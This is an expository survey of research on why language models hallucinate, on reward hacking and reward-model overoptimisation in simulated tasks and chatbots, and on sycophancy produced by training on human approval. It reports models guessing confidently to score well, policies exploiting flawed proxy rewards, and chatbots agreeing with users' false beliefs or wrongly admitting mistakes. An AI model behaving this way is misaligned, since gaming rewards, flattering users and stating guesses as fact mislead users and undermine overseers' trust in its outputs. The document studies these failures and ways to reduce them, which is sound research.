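Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the theory to errors of every kind, and to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". They compared writing with a classification test, in which the task is to tell valid statements from errors. Half of the statements are valid ones drawn from real text, and the other half are errors chosen at random.

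Any language model can take this test. Let $|V|$ be the number of plausible valid statements and $|E|$ the number of plausible errors. The test counts a statement as accepted if the model would generate it with a probability above $1/|E|$. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and in real text. The proof counts the two kinds of mistake on the test:

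1. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of errors it accepts is therefore no greater than the probability that it writes one of them.
2. If the model rejects valid statements that make up a share $m$ of real text, a calibrated model still gives the rejected statements a total probability of about $m$. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.
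3. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so adding the two parts gives twice the test's error rate.

For example, suppose 1,000 people's birthdays appear equally often in real text. A model gives the correct date for 800 of them and picks a date at random for the other 200. For those 200 people, each combination of person and date has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model classifies them all as invalid, including the 200 correct ones. Those 200 make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. The bound therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.95%, slightly below 20% because one random guess in 365 is right.

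Kalai and colleagues then give a bound in terms of $s$, the share of the $N$ training examples that contain the only answer to their question. If every question has 364 wrong answers, as with birthdays, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Suppose a model is trained on a billion examples, and 200 million of them each answer a question that no other example answers. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it errs at least 18.9% of the time. The paper also describes a calibrated method that errs at most 20.0% of the time in this case, so the lower bound is nearly exact.

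Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the total probability of the accepted statements were too high or too low, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions, so training would tend to make that change. Reinforcement learning does not tend to reduce $\delta$ in this way. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

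Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A base model copies how often writers admit ignorance, but those writers often have facts that the model's training data lacks. An obituary gives the birthday because its author knew it. A model that answered "I don't know" for every birthday missing from its training data would avoid these errors, but it would no longer predict obituaries well.

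The inequality also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" comes too early in the sentence for it to use. If both cases are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on. A better model fixes this kind of error, but it still can't recover a fact that was never written down, such as a person's birthday.

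### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns $q$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever $q$ is above zero, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a model to grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods. They argue that adding tests for hallucination does little while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

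The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Because a benchmark is not itself a training reward, the argument that benchmarks cause hallucination depends on developers choosing data, methods and models that score well. That is plausible but isn't part of the proof. The connection is more direct when the training reward is an automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, because training then raises that score itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that the theory attributes hallucination to both lack of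 knowledge and the incentive to guess, without separating their effects empirically.

### The price of a wrong answer

The classic remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. The average score for answering is

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)\,q-\lambda$$

Abstention scores zero, so answering pays only if

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

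The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Right-or-wrong grading has no penalty ($\lambda=0$), so its threshold is zero.

Consider 100 questions. A model is 95% sure of its answer on 60 of them, 80% sure on 20 and 30% sure on the other 20, and its confidence is accurate. The table shows the average results of four policies and their scores under three penalties:

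| Questions the model answers | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score, $\lambda=0$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ | Score, $\lambda=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 79 | 21 | 0 | 79 | 58 | −110 |
| The 80 it is at least 80% sure of | 73 | 7 | 20 | 73 | 66 | 10 |
| The 60 it is 95% sure of | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 30 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model scores best by answering every question. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it does best to skip the 20 hardest questions, which loses 6 right answers and avoids 14 wrong ones. With a penalty of 9, it should also skip the middle group, which loses another 16 right answers and avoids 4 wrong ones. Removing the last 3 errors requires a penalty above 19, at which point the model abstains on every question.

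If the true reward subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, it forms a hackable pair with right-or-wrong grading, the proxy reward. Guessing on the 20 hardest questions instead of abstaining raises the proxy reward by 6 points but lowers the true reward by 8.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight an elevator can carry. They propose "open rubrics", which put the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess in a quiz and abstain when an error would be harmful. If the penalty isn't stated, no single policy in the table is best for every use.

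They tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition each model wrote two answers, checked whether they agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated, the two-answer method beat the ordinary one for every model and every penalty. (When the penalty was zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

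The threshold works only if confidence is accurate. Suppose the model in the table is right on only 85% of the 60 questions where its confidence is 95%. Under a penalty of 9, it still answers them, gets 51 right and 9 wrong, and scores −30, which is worse than if it had answered none of them. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in all four models, each of which scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the two-answer method.

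The formula also describes an ideal decision-maker. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a trained model may not follow the rule perfectly or apply it well to new questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, training on these penalties can push a model towards refusing everything.

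### Does the theory of computation make hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training. They define the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and they say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

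Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the questions, then choose a truth that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
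| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. If questions can have many possible answers, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The weakness of this argument is that the truth is chosen to contradict the models. A calculator that adds correctly is always wrong if the "truth" is defined as the sum plus one. The theorem shows that for any model there is some possible truth it gets wrong, but this doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors on the questions people actually ask. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world, but diagonalisation alone doesn't establish this.

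Some real problems are also too hard for some or all models. For example, no computer program can always decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, so any program that must answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong. Listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet is a simple task, but a fast model can't finish it when $n$ is large, because each extra letter doubles the length of the list. Leaving the list incomplete is a different kind of failure from inventing a birthday.

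A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error in practice, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but almost no user would see an error.

Kalai and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, a system that answers a fixed list of checked questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the list is correct, the system never hallucinates. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the truth is something else, so the dispute is partly about how to define hallucination. They do accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't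 apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as databases.

### Abstention and the questions left unanswered

The checked list avoids errors by leaving most questions unanswered. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions an error-free program can answer if it may say yes, no or "I don't know" and must always reply eventually. In a standard formal system of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication, the axioms prove some sentences, refute others and leave the rest undecided. No such program can say yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the undecided ones. Its yes answers would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have long known that no program that always stops can do this.

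The program must therefore abstain on infinitely many questions that have settled answers, because a list of answers could fill any finite number of gaps. The result doesn't establish how common those questions are. Imamura points out that it also depends on the subject, since a program can in principle answer every question correctly for arithmetic with addition alone.

Whether errors can be avoided also depends on the task in research on language generation, where an algorithm sees examples of an unknown language and must produce new, valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that if the candidate languages can be listed, even infinitely many of them, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies larger collections and allows errors to continue forever at a limited rate. For some collections, generation is possible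 only if a higher error rate is allowed, and for at least one, no algorithm can produce even one correct string. Avoiding errors can also reduce variety. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce some valid ones.

### Which errors are unavoidable, and for which models

A well-calibrated base model can't avoid errors about arbitrary facts that are missing from its training data. A model that has to answer every question can't avoid errors either, because some questions have no recorded answer. These limits don't apply to a model that may abstain, though it will leave some answerable questions unanswered. An answer with probability $q$ of being right adds $1-q$ errors on average, so an assistant that answers when it is less than certain will make some mistakes, whatever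 reward it was trained on.

Changing the penalty trades errors against unanswered questions, while better information improves the trade-off itself. Suppose web search raises the model's chance of being right on the 20 hardest questions from 30% to 95%. With a penalty of 9, it now gets 76 right and 4 wrong and abstains on 20. Without search, it got 57 right and 3 wrong and abstained on 40. It makes one more error with search because it answers 20 more questions. Under right-or-wrong grading, it would still guess whenever the search found nothing.

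## Experiments where the true goal is known

The proofs don't show how much harm an imperfect reward does in practice. Researchers measure this by choosing a true reward, training a system on an imperfect one, and scoring the resulting behaviour with both.

The choice of true reward can be arbitrary. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a diabetes patient, with the cost of treatment as the true reward and the risk to health as the flawed proxy. *Correlated Proxies* later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Both papers found reward hacking. Such experiments can therefore show what happens when two rewards differ in a given way, but not how far a real reward is from what people want.

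### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy. With five of the proxies, the true reward dropped as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, it dropped suddenly when networks passed a certain size and switched to a different strategy.

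Some proxies included the right things but gave them the wrong weights. In one version of Riverraid, the true reward favoured long survival and smooth flying, but the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it, presumably because erratic flying helped the plane survive. Pan and colleagues count this proxy among the four harmless ones because larger networks trained on it earned no less true reward. The count of five harmful proxies out of nine therefore depends on which kind of capability one increases.

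Other proxies measured a different concept from the true goal. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, the true reward depended on commute times, but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks made the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks kept those cars stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway far outnumbered the ones on the ramp, so average speed rose while the stranded passengers' commutes kept getting longer.

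The last kind of flaw is the wrong scope, where the proxy covers only some of the places or times that matter. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In their test, the proxy measured speed only near the merge, and the true reward again fell sharply once the networks were large enough.

The pandemic task is a less clear case of failure. The proxy reward included public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before intensive care units filled up, and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy. It counts as reward hacking here only because the researchers' true reward also accounted for public anger at strict rules when few infections were visible.

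A designer could easily have approved most of these proxies. All except average speed in the merging task were positively correlated with the true reward, even when training on them did harm. The sudden drops also make the problem hard to predict from smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to catch bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's, but each detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task. They chose the nine proxies by hand, so we can't infer from the results how often ordinary reward design fails.

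### Where the true reward peaks

Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so experiments on language models need a different stand-in for the true goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one.

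They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. Best-of-$n$ also moves the policy away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

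$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The reference policy scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the true reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For a worked case, let $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ (invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic):

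| Answers to choose from ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Going from 147 answers to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and loses a third of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

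The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the true reward is $\beta$ times $d$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4, the highest true reward rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be 2.7 times as large before further training lowers the true reward.

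More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Training a reward model on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve it, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both.

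In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as ending training early, because it limited how far the policy moved from its starting point. It did not raise the peak true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Random scoring errors alone can't explain the decline. Kwa and colleagues show that normally distributed errors that are independent of quality make the gain smaller but don't reverse it.

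The gold model also makes errors. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. This kind of experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect mistakes the two share.

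### Tests with newer models

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. Some methods train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the true reward. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not mean much. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall when reward models chose among solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with definite answers.

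*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise and fall "inevitable" for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-$n$. That is too strong if it is meant to apply to every imperfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper's own analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions.

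Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

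$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If that pattern continued, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted equally well, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

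An accurate grader doesn't necessarily make a good reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to compare short stories. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. On a fixed set of human stories, the thinking judges' verdicts matched the gold model's more often. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the answer-only judges produced the higher peak score in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system, which normally means winning about two contests in three.

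The decline could be steep. One model trained by a thinking judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached by a model whose judge had received no special training. In another test, a judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the model they were training. With thinking judges, the largest writing model peaked after far fewer training steps than the smaller ones. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of size, but they measured divergence rather than steps, so the results may not conflict.

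Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned, and that the gold model, itself answer-only, may have favoured judges of its own type. A different AI judge preferred the stories from the answer-only runs in just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold model rated the stories highly, though human readers would presumably have tired of the repetition.

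### Averaging several reward models

Reward models often make different errors, so one repair is to train several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported that this reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' set-up. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar results with less computation by giving one reward model three output layers instead of training three separate models. Combining scores adds no new information about the true reward, so it can't correct an error that all the reward models share.

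### Staying close to trusted behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* observes that designers choose proxies that work for the behaviour they have in mind. Average speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. The paper therefore requires a proxy to be correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. This excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. The paper's looser definition of reward hacking uses the same policy as its baseline.

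The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $g$ and $G$ be the gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy, each in standard deviations. Then

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the reference policy's. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, the true reward has certainly risen too as long as $\chi^2$ is below 2.8. With a correlation of 0.4, the limit drops to 1.2. That leaves a very narrow range, because a proxy gain of that size requires a $\chi^2$ of at least 1.

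The paper therefore proposes a penalty on $\chi^2$ instead of the usual KL penalty. The penalties differ in two ways. First, the $\chi^2$ penalty grows much faster for unusual behaviour. If the new policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference policy did, each visit adds 99 to $\chi^2$ but only 4.6 to the KL divergence. Second, it compares visits, whereas the usual penalty compares the choice of action in each situation. In the diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over many doses it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two comparisons are the same, so only the first difference matters.

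The table gives the median true reward over five runs. The last column is the share of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward that the $\chi^2$ penalty closed:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | Trained on true reward | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
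| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Without a penalty, training on any of the proxies did serious damage. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, every policy beat the reference policy. In the tomato task, the penalized policy also beat the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward can't have found the best policy. For the chatbot, the improvement over an ordinary KL penalty was small. There is no last figure for the chatbot because its "true" reward was another reward model, and the researchers found that a policy could hack that one too with enough training.

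The pandemic result is the weakest. A variant that applied a KL penalty to visits did better there, but closed only 21% of the gap. The proxy for this task omits political cost, and a penalty can keep the policy near sensible behaviour but can't add the missing goal to the proxy. That is probably why most of the gap remained.

The method needs a decent reference policy and the right strength of penalty. The formula for the strength depends on the correlation, which nobody can calculate exactly without the true reward, so the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one that earned the most true reward. A designer without access to the true reward couldn't choose this way and can expect somewhat worse results.

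### Correcting the reward with comparisons

A penalty leaves the faulty reward as it is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct it, by adding a learned term $g$ to the designer's proxy:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The procedure repeats four steps:

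1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect examples of its behaviour, and pair them with examples from a reference policy.
3. Ask which example in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit the answers, then start again.

The third step supplies the missing information. If cars are waiting on the ramp forever, a comparison with ordinary driving exposes the problem at once. The fourth step favours small corrections. If the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, the method is designed to leave its scores alone. If the ranking was wrong, the method favours lowering the score of the worse example over raising that of the better one, since most known cases of reward hacking come from scoring bad behaviour too highly.

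Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato tasks. Policies trained on the repaired rewards outscored the reference policy in all four. The repaired rewards also matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and using the penalties from *Correlated Proxies*. In three of the tasks, their lead was already substantial after two rounds of correction. In the traffic task, learning from comparisons alone did equally well at that stage.

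When the researchers trained longer on the corrected rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the diabetes task. The corrected reward there was still a proxy, and with more training the model learned to exploit its remaining errors.

The method also comes with a proof that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy once the policy stops changing, but only if the comparisons contain no mistakes and judge each decision against the best one available. The experiments didn't meet this condition, because they used simulated comparisons generated from the true reward with some random error. A real person would find the comparisons harder to make. In the diabetes task, they would have to judge which of two 20-day records was better, each with 5,760 steps at five-minute intervals. The method has looser requirements for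 the reference policy, since even a randomly initialised one gave good results.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the assumption that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward under a reference policy. Many different rewards satisfy it, and the true one could be any of them. Their method looks for the policy that does best under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. In the same notation as before, that policy maximises

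$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

If the assumed correlation is right, this number is also a lower limit on the gain in true reward, and a tighter one than the limit in *Correlated Proxies*. With $r=0.8$, $g=1$ and $\chi^2=1.5$, the guaranteed gain is 0.38 standard deviations instead of 0.33. But both limits are positive in exactly the same cases, when $g^2>(1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the new limit doesn't guarantee improvement for any policy that the old one didn't already cover.

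Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same five kinds of task. Their method earned more under the worst compatible reward, but its true reward was only "competitive" with that of the earlier method. It therefore mainly protects against rewards that might have been the true one. The earlier method was weaker partly because the network that estimates changes in visits had received too little training, and training it longer made the policies more robust. In the chatbot task, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

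A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. It shows which features a policy neglects, which could help a designer revise the proxy. But its advantage shrank when the researchers tested it on features that weren't in its training, which is the situation a designer faces after overlooking a feature.

Unlike the earlier experiments, these did not use the true reward to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several assumed correlations and kept the correlation whose policy had the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. They aren't measurements of the actual correlation, and the guarantee fails if the actual correlation is lower. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily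 bad. When a policy reached such situations in the tests, the researchers left those runs out of the scores and reported separately how often it happened.

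## Experiments that reward human approval

The experiments above used reward models and simulators in place of people. Other researchers have used people's own judgements as the reward, then tested the trained model on something that approval doesn't determine, such as whether its answers are correct. The best-known of these studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old and often small. Later work supports some of their findings and casts doubt on others.

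### What raters and reward models prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful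 answers, other things being equal.

They also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing sycophantic reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

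This was a severe test because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the workers couldn't look anything up. The results therefore show how graders handle very persuasive falsehoods, not how often ordinary answers fool them. But the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who did might have liked the sycophantic replies more.

### When optimisation makes sycophancy worse

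Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise a text more when the user liked it.

The reward model also missed good answers that were available. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and had a grader pick one. An ideal grader that always preferred the truth still picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because the samples included nothing better. The Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time.

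A later analysis explains why the same kind of training can push either way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the user states a false belief and the reference policy agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among the others, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the size of the KL penalty. At the optimum of the standard objective, the share of agreeing answers has changed by

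$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training with $\beta=1$ raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and training with $\beta=0.5$ raises it to about 65%. If the model agrees only 1% of the time at the start, $\beta=1$ raises the rate to 2.7%. If corrections score higher, the same training reduces agreement. Optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it, so Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the comparisons.

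Even if raters usually prefer agreement, corrections can have a higher average score, because the size of each preference counts too. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth, outstanding correction only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall. In the Bradley–Terry model, though, it scores 0.4 points above each of the nine and 4.6 points below the tenth, so the corrections score higher on average.

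To see how common the bias is, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, which would explain why the overall effect varies with the mix of prompts.

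They also derive the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from growing, which deducts $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of each agreeing answer whenever that number is positive. They didn't train a model with it. A cruder deduction reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling in a 2024 experiment they cite. Either version needs a program that detects agreement, and a model trained further could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

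### Sycophancy that comes before the reward

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through each stage of training. They measured how often the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. In all nine pairings of model and behavior, the model that had only learned to imitate example answers was at least 92% as sycophantic as it was after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

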